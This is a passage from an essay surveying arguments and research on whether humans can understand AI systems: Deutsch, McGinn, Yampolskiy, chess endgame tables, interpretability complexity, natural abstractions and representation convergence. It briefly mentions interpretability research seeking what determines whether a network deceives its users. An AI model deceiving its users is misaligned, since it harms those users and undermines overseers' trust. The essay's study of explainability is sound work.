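Davidson's practical argument is also weaker for a neural network than for a stranger. Researchers can find evidence of a concept by disabling part of the network, without treating its activations as speech, so they could find a concept that nobody can translate.

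### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being could. His argument draws on a result about computers from 1936, when the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that can imitate any other machine of the same general type, given the right instructions. Ordinary computers can do this too, apart from their limited memory, so an old laptop can do any calculation that a supercomputer can, given enough storage and time.

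Applied to people, the argument goes like this:

1. A universal computer can run any program.
2. A person with enough paper and time can follow any program by hand.
3. Any thinker, whether human or machine, understands things by running some program.
4. So no explanation is closed to people, except because they lack memory or speed, and tools can supply those.

Deutsch thinks that claiming part of the world is beyond human explanation, however much memory or speed we add, amounts to claiming that it has no explanation. He thinks this resembles belief in the supernatural.

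The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because a person can follow a program without understanding it. For example, a clerk can use an ancient method to find the largest whole number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The clerk divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, 147. Dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. The clerk can follow this rule for years without making a mistake and still have no idea why it works.

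The rule works because any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides what is left after taking 462 away from 1,071 twice. Every step therefore keeps the same common divisors while making the numbers smaller. The clerk could learn this in a few minutes, but not just by following the rule more times. This explanation is also much shorter than a list of worked examples, which fits the view, adopted by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that understanding is closely related to compression. They add that compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand.

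A defender of Deutsch can say that the clerk should instead follow the program of a mind that understands the method. Suppose she could simulate, on paper, every neuron of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss while he worked out a proof. The simulated Gauss might understand the proof, but the clerk would still only be adding and multiplying numbers. Deutsch's conclusion requires that she be able to learn to think as Gauss did, and Turing's result does not show that.

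Fodor made a similar point about psychologists who hoped to build mental abilities out of simple elements, as programmers do. He accepted that such elements could in principle make up something as complicated as the system that analyses speech, but he denied that this showed how anyone could learn such a system from experience. Similarly, a brain might be able to carry out every step of an alien way of thinking yet have no way to acquire it.

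Some limits might also have nothing to do with memory or speed. McGinn rejects the idea that a rational mind can extend itself to every concept. He thinks people cannot conceive of a bat's experience, even though it may be quite simple. If he is right, having more paper to write on would not help. But this is again a limit on knowing what an experience feels like, whereas Deutsch's claim is about explanations.

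Deutsch thinks that people understand things by guessing explanations and then criticising them, not merely by following programs, and that nothing limits what they can guess. This last claim may be true, but Fodor and Chomsky deny it, and it needs its own support. The argument from computers shows only that people could carry out any kind of calculation a machine does, given enough time and paper, though they may need far more of both than anyone has. If people cannot understand a machine, it is not because its kind of calculation is impossible for them in principle.

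### Having a true theory without being able to picture it

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". In the representational sense, people understand something if they have a true and coherent account of it. In the psychological sense, they understand a theory if they can grasp it, whether or not it is true. Astronomers who believed that the Sun moved round the Earth understood their theory, but not why the Sun seems to move.

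A theory can therefore be true even if nobody can grasp it intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry suggest quantum superposition, the idea that a particle can be in two places at once, as a possible example. Perhaps no human can ever make intuitive sense of that, but physicists can still use equations to describe how particles behave. The table gives examples of the four combinations.

| | People can grasp the theory | People cannot grasp the theory |
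|---|---|---|
| **The true theory is within reach** | The Earth moves round the Sun | Quantum superposition, perhaps |
| **The true theory is out of reach** | A false theory of consciousness that people find satisfying, if McGinn is right | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence shows at most that people could not grasp the true theory of consciousness. McGinn describes how baffling and eerie the link between mind and brain seems, but people can be baffled by a theory they already have. To show that the theory itself is out of reach, he would also have to show that no future science could produce it.

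This criticism fits some of McGinn's steps better than others. When he invites readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, he relies on what they find intuitive. But he also claims that people form theoretical concepts by extending what they have observed, and that claim is about which theories they can reach. The better reply to it is that physicists have formed concepts such as superposition, which is not a smaller version of anything people have seen.

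Vlerick and Boudry also point out that intuitions can change. They quote Robert McCauley, who notes that people once found it contrary to common sense that the Earth moves, that tiny organisms can kill people, and that solid objects are mostly empty space. Schoolchildren now learn all three. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn has not shown that any areas are closed to the human mind, not that they have shown none are.

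Equations can give people access to things they cannot picture. Unlike the clerk with her rule, a physicist who uses an equation for a particle can say what its terms stand for, work out what would change in a different experiment, and notice when an answer must be wrong. A complete file of a neural network's weights is also accurate, but having it does not give anyone these abilities. Understanding a network therefore takes more than an accurate representation of it, though it may not require an intuitive picture.

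Groups can also divide a theory that is too large for one person, but this may not give anyone an understanding of the whole. Suppose a machine's concept has ten parts and ten people each understand one. Together they might predict what the machine will do in every case, though none of them could explain why the parts belong together. Whether the group understands the concept then depends on whether prediction is enough for the purpose at hand.

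### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory optimism is a principle about intelligences that fall within "some explanatory complexity class" and contain "implicit explanatory knowledge", such as a network that has learned a general method for solving a problem. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak form is that they can understand most of its important behaviour.

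In the principle, Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people enough time, good and concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. A network whose workings nobody could remember would therefore not refute even the strong form if people could understand it with notes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no proof or other argument for either form. They invite other researchers to state the principle more exactly and then prove or refute it. They leave the term "explanatory complexity class" undefined. In computer science, a complexity class is a group of problems that need similar resources, such as time or memory. They hope for a similar classification of minds, in which any mind could explain any other in its class, much as one universal computer can imitate another. They take the comparison with computers from Deutsch.

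The principle's meaning depends heavily on this missing definition. If the class includes only intelligences that humans can understand, the principle is true by definition and uninformative. If it includes every system that a computer could run, the principle is close to Deutsch's claim and needs better support than his argument from computers. A useful definition would let researchers check whether a network belongs to the class before they understand it.

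The weak form also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest it could be measured as the share of variation in a network's behaviour that people can explain. But suppose an explanation accounts for 9,900 of a model's 10,000 answers, and the other 100 include every case where the model gave dangerous advice. By that measure people would understand 99% of the model's behaviour, but they couldn't explain the dangerous advice, which they most needed to understand.

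Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak form "load-bearing" for interpretability. If it is false, they expect the field to meet obstacles it cannot overcome, and they think researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the branch that looks for the mechanisms inside a network) should consider working on something else. This may be too pessimistic. If people could understand only a fifth of what mattered in a network, the weak form would be false, but researchers would still have good reason to look for that fifth, because it might include what determines whether the network deceives its users.

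## Explanations that are too long to take in

An explanation can use only familiar ideas and still be too long for a person to take in. Each line of a telephone directory is easy to read, but nobody can absorb the whole book. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle allows people notes, tools and time, but it also assumes that somebody can supply a concise explanation, and some machine decisions may not have one.

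### Two definitions and a loan

Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI is bound to make decisions that humans cannot fully understand. He calls a system unexplainable if nobody can give an explanation of certain decisions that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. The two claims are nearly the same, because an accurate explanation that no human can completely understand is not comprehensible.

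Both definitions require perfect accuracy and concern only some decisions. In his conclusion he claims more broadly that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. One of his own examples makes this hard to accept. A chess program justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. If Black has only one legal reply each time, the explanation is a single line of twelve moves, and a club player can check all of it.

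His main example is a bank whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant to approve or refuse a loan. The bank could give a refused applicant all hundred facts and the network's weights, which would be accurate but useless to her. Or it could name the one or two most important facts. She would understand that, but the other facts also contributed, and a decision based only on the top one or two might have gone the other way.

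The length of an explanation also depends on what the applicant asks. Yampolskiy points out that engineers can in principle turn any network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand. A tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,048,576 endings, too many for anyone to take in. But a single applicant's path includes only twenty questions. She could read it in a minute, though she would not learn why the tree is structured that way.

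### The counting argument

Yampolskiy also offers a mathematical argument. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He treats this as lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can restore the original exactly. Some files cannot be shortened this way, so he concludes that some decisions cannot be explained.

The reason is that there are too few short descriptions. Take strings of 20 bits, where each bit is a 0 or a 1. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. The number of descriptions with 10 bits or fewer, including the empty one, is

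1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047.

Each description can stand for only one string, or the computer could not determine which string to restore. So at most 2,047 of the strings, under 0.2%, can be halved in length without loss. At any length, fewer than one string in 500 million can be shortened by 30 bits or more.

The arithmetic is correct for strings picked at random, but training does not pick networks at random. The string 01010101010101010101 is one of the few that can be compressed, because "01 ten times" describes it completely. If the bank's hundred facts are all answers to yes-or-no questions, there are about 10³⁰ possible applications, and a lending rule is a list that gives a yes or no for each. Almost all such lists have no description much shorter than themselves. But a network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each describes its whole list in 160,000 bits, so its rule is one of the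 very rare compressible ones.

A network that does well on loan applicants it has never seen must have found some regularity, and regularities make short descriptions possible. If coin flips decided who repaid, a network could memorise the outcomes for 10,000 past customers, but it would be right about only half of the new ones.

The description may still be too long for a person to take in. The 160,000 bits are far fewer than 10³⁰, but they would still fill many pages with numbers. A network may also have learned thousands of small, unrelated regularities. Neither the counting argument nor the network's success on new cases shows whether a trained network has a short explanation.

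Yampolskiy thinks engineers should discourage machines from making only decisions they know to be explainable, because such machines would pass over better decisions and might be less safe as a result. This problem arises only when the best decision has no short explanation, and the bank cannot tell from the counting argument how often that happens.

### What two reasons out of a hundred leave out

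Lossless compression also keeps details that nobody asked about. An applicant may be content with an explanation that is nearly right, and how accurate a short one can be depends on the weights. Yampolskiy gives no weights, so the following figures are only illustrative.

Suppose the network simply computes a score,

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀,

and the bank approves everyone with an above-average score. Suppose also that the hundred inputs are independent of each other and vary equally. The share of the variance in the score that comes from the two inputs with the largest weights is then

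(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₁₀₀²).

If all the weights are equal, this is 2/100, or 2%. If each weight is half the one before, the squares are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 4/3. The first two add up to 5/4, about 94% of the total. If the inputs also follow a bell curve, someone who knows only the top two can predict the bank's decision 92% of the time with the halving weights, but only about 55% of the time with equal weights, barely better than chance.

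Both banks use a hundred inputs, so the number of inputs does not determine whether a short explanation is enough. The bank with equal weights can explain its rule exactly in one sentence, by saying that it adds up all hundred facts and counts each the same. If the facts are yes-or-no answers, it can tell an applicant that 43 of them were in her favour and she needed 51. Picking out the top two is a bad way to shorten this particular rule. A rule is hard to shorten when its hundred weights are similar in size and follow no pattern.

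Real data are easier to summarise because income, savings and rent tend to go together, so a few combinations of facts may account for most of the variance. But real networks are harder to explain because they do more than add up the separate effects of each fact. For example, a large loan may count against an applicant with a low income and in favour of one with a high income. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of these combinations could have its own effect on the network's output.

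### Finite brains, unprovable truths and IQ

Yampolskiy has also argued from the size of the brain that no human could ever fully understand a much larger mind. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and there could be minds with far more, so a human could not have a separate mental state for each state of such a mind.

This argument works only if fully understanding something means having a separate thought for each of its states. A warehouse of memory chips could have more possible states than a brain, but an engineer can understand how it works without thinking about each pattern of ones and zeros it might store, because every cell works the same way. The argument rules out knowing a larger mind state by state, but people can't know the warehouse that way either.

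Yampolskiy also compares explanations with proofs. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent and usable set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers without a proof. Yampolskiy maps an AI's decisions onto such statements and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the mapping need not preserve what a decision was about. A more serious problem is that a network reaches each decision by a finite calculation, and the record of that calculation is a proof that the input leads to the output. There may be no proof that the decision was the best one possible, but that is a different question from why the machine made it.

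Yampolskiy's suggested barrier at an IQ of 250 fits the problem of length especially poorly. A thousand-page explanation may have no page harder than the first. A person of ordinary ability could then check any page, but even the cleverest person alive could not keep all thousand in mind. Yampolskiy does add that limited memory and attention may put even fairly easy concepts out of reach, and those limits matter more here than IQ.

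Deutsch replies that tools can supply memory and speed. They can store an explanation of any length, but a person still has to take it in. Reading out a billion weights at one per second would take nearly 32 years without sleep.

### Chess endgame tables

Chess endgames let us study length separately from the other obstacles, because people wrote the rules and computers have worked out the answers. To make a table for king and queen against king and rook, a computer lists every legal position and marks the checkmates. It then marks the positions from which White can give checkmate in one move, and next those where every move by Black leads to one of these. It keeps working backwards until it finds no more positions to mark. White cannot force a win from any position left unmarked.

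In *Human Window on the World* (1985), the computer scientist Donald Michie describes how Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories did this for all four million or so positions. The side with the queen can win from nearly all of them in at most 35 moves.

Strong players believed they knew how to win this ending. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, quote Michie's report of two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, who tried it against Thompson's table at a conference in Toronto in 1977. They repeatedly played the queen's side and could not win. The two masters wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not tell them because his table contained only positions and moves.

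ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* describes the same thing happening to top players at a tournament in New Jersey, including the six-time United States champion Walter Browne, though it dates the table to the early 1980s. By the usual account, Browne then studied the ending and beat the table on his second attempt. He captured the rook on the fiftieth move, the last before his opponent could have claimed a draw. An expert could learn to win, though he played much less efficiently than the table.

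Experts have learned other things from the tables. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress. The tables show that the bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves, and anyone can learn this in a few seconds. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on detailed study of the tables.

This treatment has not worked on the longest wins. With six pieces on the board, the longest forced mate takes 262 moves, and with seven it takes 549. Nobody has finished the tables for eight pieces, but in 2021 a targeted search found a position where the winning side needs 584 moves to reach mate or a decisive capture or promotion. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long six-piece wins and thought a grandmaster understood them no better than a beginner did.

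The tables also show why compression is a poor measure of an explanation. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions, and one compressed version takes up 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. But a computer with enough time could recover every answer from just the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line to the end. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that a program of that kind would take up roughly 10,000 bytes, making it nearly two billion times smaller than the compressed tables.

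Endgame play is therefore extremely compressible, but people still do not understand it. The short description is of little use to them because they cannot carry out the search it requires. They lack an account that is both short and quick to use. For the longest wins, nobody has found such an account or proved that none exists.

### Michie's human window

In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982), Michie called the region where such accounts would lie the "human window". Van Emden and Vellino explain it with the queen and rook ending. The table is at one extreme. A person could look up the position and play the move, but the table doesn't show why the move is good. The short program that searches everything is at the other extreme. A person can easily see that it is correct, but can't hold enough in memory to follow it through more than a few layers of moves and replies.

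Some programs fall between the extremes, trading memory against calculation. One type groups positions that require the same move and describes each group by features a player can recognise. Another splits the ending into stages, each with a goal that makes the rest easier, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program searches only as far as the next goal.

Splitting a search into stages greatly reduces the calculation. If there are ten possible moves at each turn, looking twelve turns ahead means examining 10¹² lines, while three stages of four turns each require only 3 × 10⁴, or 30,000. A person still can't examine that many one by one, but a player who knows the goal can ignore most of them. An account lies in the human window if a person can both see why it works and carry it out.

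The window may be empty for some tasks. Michie thought that researchers in machine intelligence should check this for each task and write their programs to fit inside the window where they can. He cared about this because people have to supervise machines. In the 1970s the Hoogovens steel company used a computer to control a rolling mill and kept human operators to override it in an emergency. The operators could not make sense of what the computer was doing, so they were tempted to interfere when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they should have.

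### The cost of finding a short explanation

Finding a short explanation takes work, even when one exists. Complexity theorists study how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) applies this analysis to questions an applicant might ask about a yes-or-no decision.

An applicant might ask for the smallest change to her application that would reverse the decision, or for the smallest set of facts that would guarantee the same decision whatever the other facts were. With her form half filled in, she might ask how many ways of completing it would lead to approval. The table shows how hard these questions are to answer for a simple weighted sum, a decision tree and a neural network with several layers.

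| Question | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of facts that settles it | Easy | Hard | Probably harder still |
| Number of completions that lead to approval | Hard | Easy | Hard |

"Easy" means that the work grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every set of facts soon becomes impractical. A hundred facts have about 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need 40 trillion years. Whether the weighted sum or the tree is easier to explain depends on what people want to know, but the neural network is not easy on any of the questions.

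An explanation that is easy to find can still be long. In the earlier loan score, each yes-or-no fact counts as +1 or −1, and any total above zero means approval. With equal weights, the shortest set of facts that guarantees approval contains 51, because with 50 the rest could still cancel them out. If each weight is half the one before, the first fact alone settles every decision, since all the others add up to slightly less.

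In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the search for circuits, which are parts of a network that can produce some behaviour by themselves. A network with only 300 units has about 10⁹⁰ possible selections of units. They proved that many versions of the search are computationally hard, and that some remain hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are kept small or an approximate answer is enough. They also found easier versions, in which researchers accept a circuit that works even if it isn't the smallest.

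These are results about the worst case. A problem counts as hard if every fast method fails on some networks, even if those networks look nothing like the ones people train. In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of three units is hard in this sense, but engineers now train networks with billions of weights. They can do this because they don't need the best possible weights and because the data have structure. Trained networks might also have structure that makes circuits easy to find, though nobody has proved that they do.

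The results give researchers a reason to be careful about what they claim, because a fast method may find a good circuit without any guarantee that there isn't a smaller or more faithful one. But the computer does the searching, and a person may understand the result at once, however long the search took.

### Whether more accuracy must mean less understanding

Many researchers think people must give up some accuracy to get an explanation they can follow. Weld (2018) argues in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* that ease of understanding and faithfulness almost always conflict. A full trace of a network with millions of units is too complex to understand, and any simplification leaves something out.

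That conflict arises when explaining a complicated model, but sometimes a simpler model works just as well. Weld describes a system that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia by adding up 56 components, each based on one or two facts. Doctors can look at a graph of each component. Models of this type can compete with neural networks when the number of meaningful facts is moderate.

The graphs for the pneumonia model showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, which no doctor would expect. The researchers concluded that asthma patients had probably done well because they got prompt and aggressive treatment. The model could therefore have badly underestimated the danger to an untreated asthma patient. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see an error that its accuracy on test data had hidden. Weld found that readable models performed much worse than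 neural networks on images, sound and text, where the inputs run into the millions.

Weld proposes letting people ask follow-up questions about complicated models. A user might start with a rough explanation, ask for more detail about women over 50, and then ask which training examples mattered most. She would never take in the whole model, but she could examine any part she doubted in as much detail as she liked. This makes the length of an explanation less of a problem if she knows where to look, but it does not help much with faults in parts of the model she never thinks to ask about.

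Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, claims that the trade-off is a matter of physics. As a machine's predictions approach the best accuracy that its environment allows, Li argues, any given observer must find it less and less interpretable. The argument begins with Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A mind with limited power can therefore process only so many bits in a given time. Li postulates that this sets the largest step a mind can grasp as a single meaning,

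*B* ≈ *P* Δ*t* / (*kT* ln 2),

where *P* is the mind's power and Δ*t* is the time the step takes. A machine with far more power could grasp larger steps, and humans could only check its results and memorise them.

*B* is far too large to be what limits human understanding. Li gives the human brain a power of about 20 watts. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so *B* is about 7 × 10²¹ bits for a step of one second. The compressed seven-piece chess tables contain about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits. If *B* were the limit, a person could absorb all of them in less than a millionth of a second. The actual limit must be much tighter, such as short-term memory, which Yampolskiy puts at about seven items.

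Greater accuracy can also come with a shorter explanation. When Johannes Kepler replaced circles upon circles with ellipses, astronomers could predict the planets' positions more accurately and had less to learn. And if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, with no other pattern, no rule can predict its flips more accurately than the four-word rule "guess heads every time".

Li's main example is AlphaGo's move 37, but experts who first dismissed it as a mistake later saw it as decisive. Li's conclusion would hold for a strategy that nobody could break into steps small enough for a person to follow. The longest chess endgames may involve such strategies, but Li does not show that accurate machines in general use them.

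## How far machines and humans form the same concepts

A short explanation usually relies on concepts that both sides already have. One chess player can tell another that a knight has an outpost, meaning a square where enemy pawns cannot drive it away, instead of going through a page of moves. The remark is useless to someone who has never learned what an outpost is. How often machines' explanations will fail for this reason depends partly on how many concepts only machines have, the region marked M−H in Schut and colleagues' diagram. Nobody can list these concepts, so researchers mostly study them indirectly, by comparing how different networks and people group the same things.

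### Why different learners might agree

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners in the same world settle on roughly the same concepts, because some summaries of that world are much more useful than others. John Wentworth, who set out a plan to test it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), gives the example of a gear. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the angle the gear has turned. A person and a machine that both predict gearboxes well therefore have the same reason to track that angle.

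Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system, that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and that many kinds of learner arrive at them. The first claim could be true and the second false if machines found useful summaries that no human language has a word for. Wentworth calls the hypothesis empirical, and in 2021 he thought researchers still lacked the tools to test it.

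Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have since proved a result about when one agent's concept must translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two separate portions of gas in a container, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice uses temperature, Λ, which has two properties, at least approximately:

- Mediation: once Alice knows the temperature, one portion tells her nothing more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
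- Redundancy: she can work out the temperature from either portion alone, so Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂).

Bob can use any hidden variable that accounts for everything the two portions have in common. Temperature is one of those things, so his variable must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only concepts with both properties have this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either portion as his variable, so his variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's concept only if she can compute her concept from either portion alone.

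The result holds roughly when its conditions hold roughly. If Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then 1,000 times more, both batches will nearly always have the same majority. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem implies that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority.

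The theorem offers only limited reassurance about machines. Concepts with both properties do not always exist. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob predict equally well, so it does not cover a machine that has noticed a connection people have missed, which is the case where we would expect to find machine-only concepts. Even when Bob's concepts determine Alice's, he may be unable to work hers out. For example, the rules of chess determine the result of every endgame, but knowing them has not helped anyone understand the 549-move win.

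### Measuring whether networks agree

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They give three reasons. Few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks at once, so networks that do more tasks have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best option. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, which keeps large ones from each finding a different complicated one.

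To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose activations in the vision model were closest to its own. They did the same for the captions in the language model, and counted how many of the ten were the same. With *k* = 10 neighbours, the score for picture *i* is

*s*ᵢ = (number of neighbours in both lists) / *k*,

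and the models' overall score is the average. If a lighthouse has three neighbours in common, it scores 0.3. Choosing neighbours at random would give about 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16. That is far above chance, though it means the models share fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

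They also reproduced an earlier finding that language models that learned about colours only from text place them at distances similar to those people perceive, with orange near red and far from blue. But they warn that convergence might partly reflect developers' aims, because developers often try to build systems that think like humans. They limit their argument to systems that have to do many tasks well, and expect that special-purpose systems, such as a program that only plays chess, might find shortcuts of their own.

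In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways bigger models can score higher on similarity without being more alike. Bigger models usually have longer lists of activations, and on some measures two long lists of unrelated numbers look similar by chance when there are only 1,024 examples. Bigger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. With more pairs to choose from, the best match tends to be higher by chance.

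Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and recomputing the score each time. They set zero at a level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the original score is 0.30 and this level is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.07.

For 204 pairs of models, the correction removed much of the trend in measures of the overall layout. The correlation between language ability and one such measure, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them.

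That conclusion is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the way the correction handles the best match among layers can make the trend in overall layout disappear, so networks may still be converging overall. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

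The agreement on neighbours may also be coarser than it looks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a small collection, a vision model and a language model may choose the same neighbours for a car because there are hardly any other vehicles. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same model of car, so their choices, though both sensible, no longer match.

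When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so size alone does not explain the fall. The score between vision and language models also held steady as the collection grew when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Both kinds of model therefore group cars with other cars, but they arrange the cars within that group differently. Longer captions raised the score only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among the 55 language models they tested, the recent ones that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched vision models more closely.

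The fine distinctions may matter most for explanation. A doctor can already tell a lung from a liver. If a machine can make a distinction she can't, it is more likely to be between a dangerous shadow on a lung and a similar harmless one.

Networks can have similar activations without having learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score (CKA) of 0.612 between trained language models, but 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. Networks of the same design process inputs alike partly because of that design. Among the trained models, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, the similarity was mostly in how they processed the input and did not extend to how they reached their decisions.

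Most of these comparisons are between machines. Nearly all the machines learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write, so their agreement could reflect human interests as much as the structure of the world. That would make today's models easier for people to understand, but the agreement would be weaker evidence about a system that learned from something else.

### Where networks and people differ

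Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that image classifiers use patterns that people cannot see. Researchers already knew that changing a dog photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a network call it a cat. Many considered this a fault in the network. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the slight changes contained real information about cats.

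Researchers altered every picture in a training set so that a network would classify it as some other, randomly chosen class, then labeled it as that class. A person would see dogs, ships and frogs, mostly with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

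In a stricter version, every picture got the label of the next class on the list, so what a person could see in it consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs right. The faint patterns must therefore predict the true class in real photographs.

These patterns are good candidates for machine-only concepts, because they affect what networks do but people do not use them. The experiment leaves open whether people could understand them. People cannot see the patterns unaided, but a computer can make them more visible, and nobody has shown that they would make no sense after long study. They may also be thousands of small regularities with no common idea behind them, in which case the difficulty would be the length of the explanation.

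Feather and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where a network treats two things as the same and people do not. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, they borrowed the word "metamer" from the study of colour, where it means physically different lights that look identical. They started with noise and adjusted it until the activations it produced at a chosen layer of the network matched those produced by a real photograph or speech recording. The network then classified the result the same way as the original.

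People named each picture by choosing from 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could usually recognise metamers that matched an early layer. They often could not recognise those that matched a late layer, and for many networks they did little better than chance. A picture can therefore contain everything such a network responds to when it detects a bird, even though people see no bird in it.

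Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, so much of the difference seems peculiar to each network. This counts against the idea that machines share a set of concepts hidden from people. Metamers were easier to recognise when the network's training had included pictures altered to fool it, so at least some of the difference depends on how engineers train a network.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce another difference between networks and people. They used a test in which a person or a network sees three pictures and picks the odd one out, so guessing is right a third of the time. Networks often agree with people about small differences, such as those between breeds of dog, but less often about broad ones. They may group a lizard with a plant because both are green, while most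 people would group the lizard with another animal.

Researchers first adjusted one model to predict a large set of human choices, then used it to label many new pictures with the choices people would probably make. Training other networks on these labels brought their choices closer to people's for both broad and fine distinctions. The networks also became better at learning new categories from a few examples. But this training changes the networks without teaching people anything. A network whose groupings now match ours might still contain a less prominent distinction that we lack.

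### Human concepts inside chess programs

AlphaZero learned without human photographs, text or games, so the concepts it shares with people are better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than anything in a language model. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues used probes to search for such concepts. A probe is a small classifier or formula that researchers train on a network's activations to see whether it can predict a given concept from them. Most of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program whose engineers had written rules for things like material, mobility and king safety.

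McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout its training and tried each probe at each depth. Early in training, the probes could detect little beyond what was obvious from the board. Many concepts became detectable between roughly 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, out of a million. Simple ones, such as whether a king is in check, were detectable within the first few blocks of layers, while those that require looking ahead, such as a threat of checkmate, became clearer deeper in the network. The network learned what the pieces are worth before it learned much about king safety, as people usually do.

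The probes were not perfectly accurate, and a network does not always use a concept that a probe can detect in it. AlphaZero also learned a game that people had designed. Still, it came to represent something close to the human idea of king safety without anyone programming that idea into it.

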